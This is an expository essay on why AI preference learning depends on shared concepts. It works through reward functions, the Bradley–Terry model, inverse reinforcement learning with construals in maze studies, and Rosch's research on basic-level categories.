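# Which concepts an AI should share with people before it learns their preferences

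## Why learned preferences depend on concepts

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate what a person wants from their choices, ratings, corrections or demonstrations. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal down in full, as with a household robot, a meal planner or a chat assistant. To learn from a choice, such a system must first describe it using concepts. A concept, whether in a mind or a computer, groups different things that count as the same for some purpose. In *Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch describes grouping as treating distinguishable objects or events equivalently, and counts it among the most basic functions of living creatures.

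How an AI groups things determines how far it generalizes a preference it has learned. When someone turns down a dish, they give evidence about that dish. To predict what they will want for dinner tomorrow, the AI must also assume which other dishes share whatever made them refuse. Psychologists have studied how people form and name such groupings for half a century, and AI designers might be able to use their findings.

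### How a system turns choices into a reward function

Many preference-learning systems estimate a reward function, which gives outcomes numerical scores to represent what a person wants. A system could copy the person's behaviour instead, but that helps little in situations the person has not yet faced. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the advantage of a reward function with a system that infers from someone's meals at home that they dislike spinach, and can then anticipate what they will do in a restaurant. This inference looks easy because spinach at home and spinach in a restaurant so obviously fall under the same concept.

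A reward function scores a situation through its features, where a feature is one measurable aspect that the function can weigh. For a robot that carries a coffee mug, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, mention the efficiency of the movement, the orientation of the mug and its distance from the user's possessions. The simplest reward function is a weighted sum:

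R(x) = θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

Here φ(x) is the list of feature values for option x, and θ is the list of weights. A negative weight means the person dislikes the feature. The robotics study *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) uses this form and updates its estimate of θ by Bayes' rule after each of the user's choices. Only θ is specific to the user. The choices adjust these weights but not the features, which come from a separate source.

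Scores do not yet predict choices, since people are inconsistent. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

When two options have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 2 raises the probability for the higher-scoring option to 88%, and a gap of 4 raises it to 98%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that only the difference between scores matters. A larger gap makes the preference more reliable. The same text treats the model as a local approximation to the complicated process by which people give feedback. One complication is that people don't notice everything. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a comparison as a measurement of what the person noticed, which can differ from the judgment they would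 reach after taking in everything relevant. For example, if a diner misses the word "tuna" on a menu, their choice of dish gives no evidence about whether they like tuna.

### One refusal, three possible lessons

Suppose, then, a user who reads menus with care. A meal-planning system offers this user two salads that are alike except that one contains tuna and the other white beans, and the user takes the beans. The objection might cover tuna, or fish, or every dish made from animals. (Let "made from animals" mean that the dish contains flesh. Eggs and cheese would raise the same problem over again.)

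Tuna, fish and animal form a taxonomy. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) defines a taxonomy as a system that relates categories by class inclusion, so that each category lies entirely within the one above it. Every tuna is a fish and every fish is an animal. A tuna salad therefore has all three features, φ = (1, 1, 1), while the bean salad has φ = (0, 0, 0).

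One user dislikes only tuna, with weights θ = (−2, 0, 0), another dislikes fish, with θ = (0, −2, 0), and a third dislikes all animal dishes, with θ = (0, 0, −2). For each of them the tuna salad scores −2 and the bean salad 0, so each would choose the beans with probability 88%. Bayes' rule favours one hypothesis over another only when the two give different probabilities to what happened. These three give the same probability, so the refusal doesn't help the system tell whether the user dislikes tuna, fish or all animal dishes, and neither would ten more refusals of tuna. The system does learn that the three weights add up to something negative, around −2 if the user keeps choosing the beans 88% of the time, but the choices contain no information about how to divide that total. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, states the general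 result that comparisons can identify only those directions in the parameters that affect differences in reward.

The three users start to choose differently as soon as the menu changes. Each number below is the probability that the user picks the new dish over an otherwise identical bean dish.

| New dish | Objection to tuna | Objection to fish | Objection to animal dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna pasta | 12% | 12% | 12% |
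| Grilled salmon | 50% | 12% | 12% |
| Chicken curry | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Mushroom risotto | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system that guesses too narrowly what a user dislikes will offer salmon to someone who hates fish, and that person will probably complain. A guess that is too broad is harder to correct, because the system stops offering chicken and the user never gets the chance to accept it.

When the data cannot determine the weights, a learning algorithm still produces an answer, and that answer can depend on how the designer coded the features. Many algorithms penalise large weights, typically through the sum of their squares. If the three weights must total −2, the penalty is smallest when each is −2/3. The system then predicts that the user will pick salmon 21% of the time and chicken 34% of the time, which matches none of the three users. Suppose the designer had instead coded the same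 information as features that do not overlap: tuna, fish other than tuna, and animals other than fish. A tuna salad is now (1, 0, 0), so the weight on tuna must be −2, the penalty sets the other two weights to zero, and the predicted figure for salmon rises to 50%. The user is the same in both cases, so whether the system serves salmon depends on a coding choice that the designer may have made without considering users' tastes.

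### The user's representation and the system's

A representation is the whole set of features or similarities that a person or system uses to describe a situation. Bobu and colleagues write φ_H for the human's representation and φ_R for the robot's, and the same symbols can apply to any system that learns from people. The person and the system observe the same world in different ways. The person might use eyes and ears, while the system might use a camera or a database of ingredients. Each then transforms its observations into something more useful for the task. On this account, people attend to what matters for their task and often ignore the rest.

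Preference learning can go wrong because the person gives feedback on a dish as φ_H describes it, while the system fits its reward function to that feedback as though it were based on φ_R. Bobu and colleagues conclude that when the representations differ, the system may learn the wrong reward function and behave wrongly in pursuing it.

If a system's only features are "contains tuna" and "contains animal", it describes grilled salmon and chicken curry identically, as (0, 1), so it must make the same prediction for both. The user who avoids fish picks salmon 12% of the time and chicken 50% of the time. If the data include each dish equally often, the system's best prediction is 31% for both, which is 19 percentage points too high for salmon and 19 too low for chicken. More data of this kind would make the 31% estimate more precise but would not correct either error.

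The reverse problem occurs when φ_R contains a feature that φ_H lacks. If every tuna dish so far has been cold, "served cold" explains the person's refusals as well as "contains tuna" does, and the system may withhold gazpacho from someone who loves it.

Bobu and colleagues combine both faults in one measure of alignment between representations:

ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(Φ_R)

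The sum runs over situations. F is the linear transformation that best reconstructs the human's features as weighted sums of the robot's, and the first term is the error that remains. The second term subtracts a penalty for every dimension of the robot's representation, which discourages features like "served cold". The designer sets λ to balance reconstruction error against the number of dimensions. If the robot has only the features "tuna" and "animal", no F can reconstruct "fish", because salmon and chicken have the same values on both. With the non-overlapping features, F can reconstruct "fish" by adding "tuna" and "fish other than tuna".

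However, ψ misses a difference that matters in the salad example. The overlapping and non-overlapping codings are linear transformations of each other and have the same number of dimensions, so ψ gives them the same score. Yet the same algorithm predicted 21% for salmon with one coding and 50% with the other. A system can have everything it needs to express the user's preference and still generalize from a refusal in a way the user never would. Sharing concepts with someone therefore seems to require at least having the right concepts available and favouring the right ones when there is little evidence.

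After reviewing more than 100 robotics papers, Bobu and colleagues thought that robots' concepts usually fail to match people's. A designer who lists features by hand will leave some out, and a network that learns straight from sensor data needs a massive and varied set of examples before it stops relying on coincidental patterns. Their review also found that better-structured representations improve alignment but require more effort from people. Language models have since made many everyday concepts available without that effort. A model that has learned from human text already has the concepts of tuna, fish and animal, along with many finer distinctions about food, but it still does not know which of them this user had in mind when sending back the tuna salad.

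### Where the question comes from

The idea that psychology might help here goes back at least to *Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI*, a workshop paper by the AI safety researcher Kaj Sotala (2015). Sotala started from concepts such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define rigorously but on which an autonomous system may have to base its behaviour. He reviewed evidence that the human brain generates its concepts with a fairly limited set of rules and mechanisms. If so, engineers might build a system with similar mechanisms, and it might arrive at similar concepts on its own. Sotala distinguished defining a concept, which meant giving necessary and sufficient criteria for it, from specifying it, which could mean building a system that learns the concept without such criteria. He was replying to readers who found it contradictory to call for accurate specification of things that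 nobody can define. He also listed complications, including that human thought depends on having a body and that many concepts are social.

In April 2015, Sotala discussed a related hypothesis that would make a designer's job even easier, in *Concept Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For a given task and kind of data, there may be one best way to organize the data, so people and machines would tend towards the same concepts even if they worked very differently. When a commenter pressed the point further, Sotala conceded that it needed two more assumptions: that the same organization is best for brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He doubted the first, at least taken literally, and expected the second to fail for evolutionarily recent tasks such as abstract mathematics. The proposal attracted some funding. *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*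 (Kumar, 2016), a page of the Future of Life Institute, lists a recommended grant of $20,000 for a project on whether AI systems can learn moral concepts as people do.

The convergence hypothesis, if true, would explain why a machine ends up with a concept of fish. But in the tuna salad example, the machine and the person already have the concepts in question, and the hypothesis doesn't explain how to choose among them.

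*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by cognitive scientists and computer scientists, argues that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Some of its examples are machine failures, such as a classifier that attached the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. The most instructive example is about young children. When they watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, they believe the tall glass holds more, because they lack the adult's concept of volume. The paper remarks that an adult and a child might find it hard to agree on a fair allocation of juice. Both could want equal shares, so an observer who took the child's protest for greed would mistake a difference in concepts for a difference in values.

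Sharing a word doesn't guarantee sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagines a linguist hearing a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life, or an undetached part of a rabbit, and everything the linguist observes fits all three. A person's refusal of a tuna salad also fits several interpretations, but those interpretations lead to different predictions about how the person would respond to salmon.

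An AI may not need to finish learning a person's concepts before it starts learning their preferences. The 2024 paper argues from examples and reports no experiment. The 2023 paper reports an experiment with a maze task, but its method estimates a person's concepts and values together, which suggests that a "prerequisite" need not be completed first. Concepts may also depend on values, which would make a strict order impossible. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) repeats the claim that aligning representations comes first, but allows that current training methods work well where people and the system already tacitly share a representation. This version is probably more useful to a designer, because it limits the work to cases where the concepts might not match.

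### What psychology has to offer

Rosch and colleagues distinguish a basic level of category, at which people usually name things ("chair"), from the superordinate level above it ("furniture") and the subordinate level below it ("kitchen chair"). In their experiments with American students, "fish" behaved like a basic-level category, although the researchers had expected "trout" and "salmon" to do so. By extension, "tuna" would be below the basic level and "animal" above it, but the researchers tested neither word. They left out "animal" partly because people so often use it to mean "mammal". A user who is asked whether an objection covers animals may therefore think the question is only about mammals.

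There are two main theories of how people judge whether an item belongs to a category. A prototype model classifies an item by its similarity to the category's average or typical member, so an eel is a doubtful fish because it looks little like a typical one. An exemplar model adds up the item's similarity to all the members a person remembers, so an eel is more likely to count as a fish for someone who remembers other eels as fish.

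Hardly any of this research studied preferences. The participants named pictures, listed attributes and sorted objects. If a person objects to the food on their plate and calls it "fish", the name doesn't establish that they object to fish in general. A designer deciding which concepts to ask about or train first therefore needs to know which findings about how people name and sort things also hold for what people want.

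## How mismatched concepts lead to wrong conclusions about values

A system can misjudge its user for reasons unrelated to concepts. It may have seen too few choices, or the user may have pressed the wrong button. A designer must therefore first decide whether concepts are the problem. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, by Rane and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence that they can be, combining a theoretical argument, a simulation and a study of 100 people. Because it uses walkers in mazes rather than diners choosing from menus, it needs a method that can learn from a whole series of actions.

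### Inferring rewards from a series of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from what someone does over time, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the inverse method alongside its counterpart in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, a Google Maps project estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

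The method describes a task by its states, the available actions and a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. For a walker in a maze, the states are squares and the actions are steps. A step into an open square succeeds, and a step into a wall leaves the walker in place. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

An observer watches a path ζ, which lists each square the walker stood on and the step the walker took from it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate reward function:

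P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

P(R) is the probability the observer gave to R beforehand. P(ζ | R) is the probability that someone who wanted R would take this path, which is the product of the probabilities of each step. These follow the same kind of rule as the Bradley–Terry model, except that each score is now the reward of the step itself plus the discounted rewards the walker can expect afterwards.

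Those expectations depend on T. The standard method computes them from the true T, which assumes that the walker knew exactly where each step would lead. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. Rawat and Rust consider it strong, but it is hard to do without. In a maze with 100 squares and four possible moves, 300 independent numbers fully describe the walker's behaviour. By their count, the rewards, the discount factor and the walker's beliefs about T together contain more than 40,000 unknowns. Fixing T at its true value removes most of them. But if the walker's beliefs about T were wrong, the method compensates by distorting the fitted rewards.

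### How people simplify a task before they plan

People often plan with less than the truth, even when all of it is in front of them. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, use the word "construal" for the simplified version of a task that someone plans with. Their theory, value-guided construal, holds that people weigh how useful a construal is against how complicated it is. A construal c is a subset of the cause-and-effect relations in the task, such as "walking into the couch stops you", and its value is

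VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here π_c is the plan that looks best under the construal, U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real task, and |c| is the number of relations in the construal. Suppose a walker loses one point per step. A walker who accounts for a block on the direct route reaches the goal in 10 steps, while one who ignores it bumps into it and needs 14. Including the block gives a value of −10 − 1 = −11, compared with −14 for leaving it out. A second block in a far corner affects neither route, so including it too lowers the value to −12. The best construal therefore contains only the first block.

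To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people navigate twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the theory marked as worth including. They might have noticed whatever lay near their route, so the researchers ran a further experiment with 78 people, using obstacles that mattered for planning but lay far from the best path. The theory also predicted which of these obstacles people remembered, and it improved the fit more than any of ten rival predictors. The first group could see every obstacle throughout, so if they left an obstacle out of their plans, they did so through inattention.

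### Inferring what a walker noticed as well as what the walker wants

Rane and colleagues built construals into the inference. Their observer estimates the walker's own version of the transition function, T̃, together with the reward function:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

The likelihood is now the probability that someone who wants R and plans as though T̃ were true would take the path. To infer what the walker wants, the observer adds up the probability of each R across all the candidate construals.

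In one example, Alice is looking for coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can enter only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise some buildings are unlocked, she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the city will conclude that she likes the restaurant better.

In the maze version, the buildings are dark blue blocks, three squares by three. Some contain light blue squares, called notches, that a walker can pass through. A pink goal stands for one coffee shop and a yellow goal for the other. Some simulated walkers use the notches, and others treat every block as solid. In the hard case, the walker prefers pink and ignores notches. Pink is reachable without notches in only one of the three mazes, so this walker goes to pink once and to yellow twice.

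A simplified calculation shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a walker who thinks both goals are reachable picks the preferred one 90% of the time, and a walker who thinks only one is reachable always goes to that one. Each entry below is the probability of what the observer saw.

| Walker | Pink in maze 1 | Yellow in mazes 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, uses notches | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
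| Prefers yellow, uses notches | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers pink, ignores notches | 0.9 | 1 × 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers yellow, ignores notches | 0.1 | 1 × 1 | 0.1 |

The standard method considers only walkers who use notches, so it gives yellow a probability of 0.081/0.090, or 90%. If the observer starts with all four types equally likely, the joint method gives pink a probability of 0.909/1.09, or 83%. Pink is still more likely than yellow if the observer starts with as little as a 9% chance that the walker ignores notches.

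The first maze provides most of the evidence, because the walker can reach both goals there with or without notches. From the other two mazes alone, the joint method would give pink a probability of 36%. It would no longer identify the preference, but it would be unsure, whereas the standard method would give yellow 99%.

The actual simulation used the walkers' full routes and produced the same result. The reward-only model confidently assigned yellow the higher reward, while the joint model correctly assigned it to pink. When walkers used the notches, the two models performed about equally well. The result is partly built in, because the researchers generated the hard case from a construal that only the joint model could represent. The simulation shows that the error can reverse the conclusion, but not how often it would occur with real users.

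### What 100 people concluded

Rane and colleagues then gave the same problem to 100 people. Participants watched replays of four walkers and judged whether each one realised that notches were passable and whether each one preferred pink. For the walker who used notches and preferred pink, 99% identified the preference correctly. For each of the two walkers who preferred yellow, 98% did. For the fourth walker, the hard case, 70% did.

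Guessing would give 50%, so people as a group can avoid assuming that someone prefers the goal they visit more often. But the instructions helped by warning participants that notches can be hard to see and that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches. The instructions also said that each walker always picks the preferred goal if it seems accessible. Under that rule, a single trip to pink with yellow also open is enough to identify the preferred goal, but 30% got it wrong. So most people can reason about someone else's construal once the idea is introduced. The study didn't measure whether they would think of it unprompted.

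People's judgments had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint model's and 0.757 with the reward-only model's. Each correlation comes from only four pairs of numbers, one per scenario, so the correlations can't establish which model is closer to people. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to above 0.99 for the joint model, and from about −0.75 to 0.99 for the reward-only model. The hard case is better evidence, because most people chose pink there while the reward-only model strongly favored yellow.

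### How large the error can be

For a more general answer, Rane and colleagues use a theorem from another paper. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, proved a limit on how much reward a system can lose when the demonstrator's transition function differs from its own:

loss ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. The mismatch is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of outcome probabilities, for the state and action where that sum is largest. It ranges from 0 to 2, and a value of 0.1 means that 5% of the probability has moved from one outcome to another. With a discount factor of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit is 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9.

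If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no mistake can reduce the walker's discounted total by more than 10, which is the total from collecting a reward of 1 at every step forever (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). A guarantee that this mistake reduces the total by at most 9 is therefore of little use. Once the mismatch passes 0.11, the theorem's limit exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing. Ignoring a notch produces a mismatch of 2, because the step truly succeeds with probability 1 and the walker expects it to succeed with probability 0. The limit is then 180.

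A bound this loose can't show that ignoring construals is dangerous, because an upper limit on a loss is compatible with no loss. It does show that the possible loss shrinks to zero as the mismatch does, and it allows a large loss when the mismatch is large. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and conclude that the risk grows rapidly. Viano and colleagues constructed an example to show tightness, in which the loss is γ/(1 − γ) × mismatch. With the numbers above, that is 0.9, which is a tenth of the bound but still a real loss. Viano and colleagues' demonstrator also acts in a different environment from the learner's, whereas Alice plans for an imaginary city and walks through the real one. Rane and colleagues apply the theorem to her without a separate proof.

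The theorem limits lost performance, but a designer may care more about whether the inferred values are right. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a harsher result about inferred values in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every way of behaving identically. If the observer's T is even slightly wrong, the standard methods can't guarantee an error below 0.5. This is a worst case over all conceivable reward functions, and they suggest that narrowing the candidates might avoid it. Narrowing alone won't always be enough, because in the maze the standard method only had to infer which of two goals was worth more, and it still got it wrong.

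### A missing concept or a missing belief

A sceptic could accept all of this but deny that it has anything to do with concepts. Alice knows what an unlocked building is, but she doesn't know that these buildings are unlocked. T̃ is a set of expectations about what follows each action, which most people would call beliefs, and participants in the study were instructed to infer each walker's "beliefs and preferences".

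Methods for handling false beliefs already existed. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer preferences, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation together from people's routes to restaurants. In one example, someone takes a long way round to a vegetarian cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. If they thought it was open, they may have wanted noodles. In another, someone eats at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The model still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the cafe, because temptation can explain the donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The maze study, which came eight years later, has much the same structure, in that the less frequent choice reveals the preference. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*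 (2024) also infers goals and beliefs jointly from actions.

The best reason to distinguish a missing concept from a false belief is that a missing concept affects many beliefs at once. Nothing in the maze is hidden, but a walker who treats every block as solid ignores the difference between light and dark blue, and so makes the same mistake at every notch in every maze. Someone who wrongly thinks that one door is locked makes the mistake only at that door. The two explanations also predict different responses to a correction. If someone points out one open notch, a walker who lacked only that fact will start using that notch, while a walker who picks up the distinction will start using all of them. Rane and colleagues did not run this test, and their results fit either explanation.

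The right fix for a wrong conclusion about values depends on whether it came from a mismatched concept or a false belief. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) separates the features a person cares about from the person's beliefs about which features are present. It describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video the hand seemed to be holding it. They had the concept of grasping but were wrong about whether the hand had grasped the ball, so a better camera angle might have solved the problem. It wouldn't help a meal planner that has features for "tuna" and "animal" but none for "fish", because the planner lacks the concept itself.

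This also limits how far the maze result applies to the tuna salad. In the maze, the walker and the observer agree that the two goals carry reward and differ only over how to reach them. With the salad, the system doesn't know which feature carries the reward. The joint formula could be extended to cover this case by replacing T̃ with the user's features, φ_H. That seems a natural step, but the maze experiment didn't test it, and it may be complicated because people's values can influence which features they use.

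### Where the candidate construals come from

The joint model had an easy task because the researchers gave it only two construals to choose between, one with notches and one without, and one of them was always right. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a hard-coded list like this would be insufficient in real settings, which have far more features.

The theory of construal offers a way to generate the list, since any subset of the elements in a scene is a candidate construal. Seven obstacles give 2⁷ = 128 construals, and 15 vehicles on a road give 32,768. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) limited the number in traffic scenes from Waymo's driving data by considering only construals that contain a single vehicle. From 80 simulated drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, they could reliably recover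 each simulated driver's habits of attention. However, they gave their method the drivers' rewards in advance, and rewards are what a designer trying to learn people's values needs to infer.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) fitted a person's internal version of T directly to the person's actions, without a list. In a study with 12 people playing a Moon-landing game, the fitted version explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. This method also needs known rewards, but only until it has learned how someone thinks the world works. It can then infer what they want in new tasks. Reddy and colleagues found that learning a person's internal version of T and their rewards at the same time was usually too difficult in practice. A designer could follow the same order by first watching users pursue a goal the designer has set, and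 then inferring what they want when left to themselves.

Some restriction on the candidates is probably unavoidable. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a general preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both a person's rewards and how they make decisions from one set of data. A list of construals written by hand supplies some of the missing information if the designer thought of the right ones. Subsets of a scene can represent a person who overlooks something, but not one who sorts things in a way the designer never thought of. In that case the designer may have to ask the person, or look for demonstrations that leave a feature underspecified.

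Value-guided construal could also help to rank the candidates, but it complicates the maze example. Noticing the notches takes a little effort and opens the way to pink, so under the theory a walker who greatly prefers pink should notice them. The hard case makes most sense if the walker prefers pink only slightly or habitually treats blocks as solid. An observer who accepted the theory would therefore count the two trips to yellow as some evidence that the walker's preference for pink is mild.

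### Signs of the problem in a designer's own data

Inferred rewards can be wrong even when they fit the behaviour well. Rawat and Rust point out that a designer can always use the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities as the reward function. This fits the behaviour perfectly, but it can differ from the true rewards and predict badly when circumstances change. The designer learns more by fitting rewards in one setting and testing them in another that offers the same outcomes but different ways of getting them. If a user seems to prefer pink in one maze and yellow in the next, the designer should check what the user thought was possible before concluding that their tastes have changed.

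Another sign of a mismatch is an inferred preference that hardly anyone would have. An observer who assumes that people know about bike lanes might conclude that a pedestrian standing in one wants a bicycle to hit them. Banerjee and colleagues produced a similar case with a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. They tried to explain the driver's routes by reward alone, adding a possible bonus for driving on ice and letting the amount of random error and the discount factor vary, but the fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted driver crossed only the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach its destination. If a model can explain someone's choices only with a lot of random error, the designer should look at where the errors fall. Errors from a mismatched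 construal should cluster around whatever the person is overlooking, rather than scatter across the data as slips of the finger would.

The most direct check is to tell people what they might not know. Suppose the user of the meal planner refuses every tuna salad but regularly orders salade niçoise, which often contains tuna. The system could mention the tuna the next time. If the user then stops ordering the dish, they didn't know it contained tuna, and the system's concept of tuna was good enough. If they order it anyway, they probably don't object to tuna as the system defines it, and the designer has reason to look for the concept they had in mind.

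## Choosing a level of abstraction from how people name things

A meal planner that lacks the concept "fish" can learn it, but its designer must then decide whether the planner should ask its user about tuna, fish or animals. People make the same kind of choice whenever they name something, and they quickly pick the basic level, a preference psychologists call the basic-level advantage. If people also held their preferences at that level, a designer could find the right concept by listening to ordinary speech.

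### What the members of a category share

Rosch and colleagues first tested what people know about categories of different breadth. They took 90 object names from nine taxonomies, each with one broad name such as "furniture", three mid-level names such as "chair" and six narrow names such as "kitchen chair". Two hundred psychology students received nine names each, all at one level, so 20 students saw each name. The students had 90 seconds per name to list every attribute they could think of, and the researchers kept an attribute only if at least six of the 20 listed it. Seven more students then corrected the lists, and the researchers accepted only corrections that all seven agreed on.

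In another experiment, 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using each object. A movement counted if at least four of them described the same body part doing the same thing at the same point in the action. The table shows how many attributes (after correction) and movements students agreed on for the six taxonomies that Rosch and colleagues classed as non-biological.

| Taxonomy | Attributes, superordinate | Attributes, basic | Attributes, subordinate | Movements, superordinate | Movements, basic | Movements, subordinate |
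|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

On average, moving from a superordinate word such as "furniture" to a basic-level word such as "chair" adds about seven attributes, and moving down again, to a word such as "kitchen chair", adds fewer than two. For movements, the first step adds 16 and the second adds none. The students agreed on no attributes for furniture, and the only movement they all made towards it was running their eyes over it. For chairs, they listed legs, a seat, a back and arms, and they described turning round, bending the knees and letting their weight go. "Kitchen chair" added no attributes to "chair".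 Among living things, "tree" (rather than "oak"), "bird" and "fish" all behaved as basic-level words, with between 8 and 14 attributes each.

These counts might reflect how people remember words more than what they know about things. As a check, two paid participants listed attributes while looking at 20 real or pictured examples of a category. Their lists contained every attribute on the corrected lists and, on average, only one more per category.

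Rosch and colleagues also wanted a measure that did not depend on words. They traced outlines from photographs, adjusted them to the same size and laid one over another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, members of the same basic category, such as two cars, overlapped more than members of the same superordinate category, such as a car and a motorcycle. The researchers then drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it was. When both outlines came from one basic category, the students named it correctly 78% of the time. When the outlines came from different basic categories, such as a shirt and a shoe, and neither object remained recognisable, students did no better than chance at identifying the shape even as clothing.

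### What people call things

If categories become rich in shared detail at the basic level, we might expect people to name things at that level. Ninety students wrote names under pictures of objects from the same nine taxonomies, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names they gave (98.6%) were basic-level names. The students knew the other names too. A separate group who judged the names made no mistakes on superordinate names or on 32 of the 36 non-biological subordinate names, though all the subordinate names for fish caused errors. Students used basic names even when the superordinate name was more common in written English, as it was in 9 of 15 comparisons.

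In some of the students' packets, "furniture" would have been enough to single out the one chair. Other packets had two of everything, so only "kitchen chair" or "living-room chair" would have told a reader which picture the student meant. The students wrote "chair" in both cases. They may not have bothered to be more precise because nobody had to find a picture from its label. Feedback to a meal planner is often just as casual. A user who types "I didn't like the fish" has probably used the usual word for what was on the plate, rather than choosing "fish" over "tuna" to make a broader objection.

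People are also quickest to match basic-level names to pictures. Forty-five students heard a name, saw a picture and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. For correct matches they took 535 milliseconds with basic names, 591 with superordinates and 659 with subordinates. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise an object at the basic level and work out the other levels from there. The speeds suggest that basic-level words take less effort to understand. That is a better reason for a designer to prefer them than the time saved, which is far too small for an app's user to notice.

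Young children also favor the basic level. When 30 three-year-olds each named nine pictures, 269 of the 270 names were at the basic level. Even their mistakes were basic-level names, such as "blueberries" for grapes. In another task, three-year-olds saw three pictures and chose the two that were "the same kind of thing". They were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic-level category, such as two cats, but only 55% of the time when the pair shared nothing narrower than "animal" or "vehicle". Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. Four people fluent in American Sign Language, three of them deaf, knew regular signs for 90% of the non-biological basic-level categories, 33% of the broader categories and 8% of the narrower ones. Basic-level names are a reasonable starting point for a designer who needs words that a very mixed group of users will share.

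### Why the middle level wins

Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, calls a category informative if belonging to it tells you a lot about a thing, and distinctive if its members differ clearly from those of neighbouring categories. Narrower categories are more informative but less distinctive, and the basic level does well on both. Knowing that something is a vehicle tells you little about its shape, its materials or where you might find it. Knowing that it is a car tells you much of this. "Two-door sedan" adds slightly more, but two-door sedans are so like four-door sedans that telling them apart takes effort.

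An alternative explanation is based on the kinds of attributes people list. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) classified the attributes that Rosch and colleagues had collected for the non-biological taxonomies. Parts made up 20% of the attributes at the superordinate level, 64% at the basic level and 60% at the subordinate level. Parts connect how a thing looks to what people do with it. A handle, for example, is long and thin, and people use it for grasping. Tversky and Hemenway proposed that parts explain why tests of shape, movement and naming all pick out the same level.

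If they were right, the basic level might not matter much for a plate of food, which has no handle or seat. Murphy tested this with invented categories of coloured rectangles that differed in size, border and texture but had almost no parts. People who learned the categories still showed a basic level. In further experiments, information about size, colour and texture could strengthen or remove the basic-level advantage, and Murphy concluded that parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a basic level. He also cites reports of basic levels for events, personality types and computer programs. A basic level among dishes is therefore plausible, but the 1976 experiments offer little direct support for it. Rosch and colleagues limited their claims to concrete objects and left out "food" because it cuts across many other taxonomies.

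### Measuring how useful a category is

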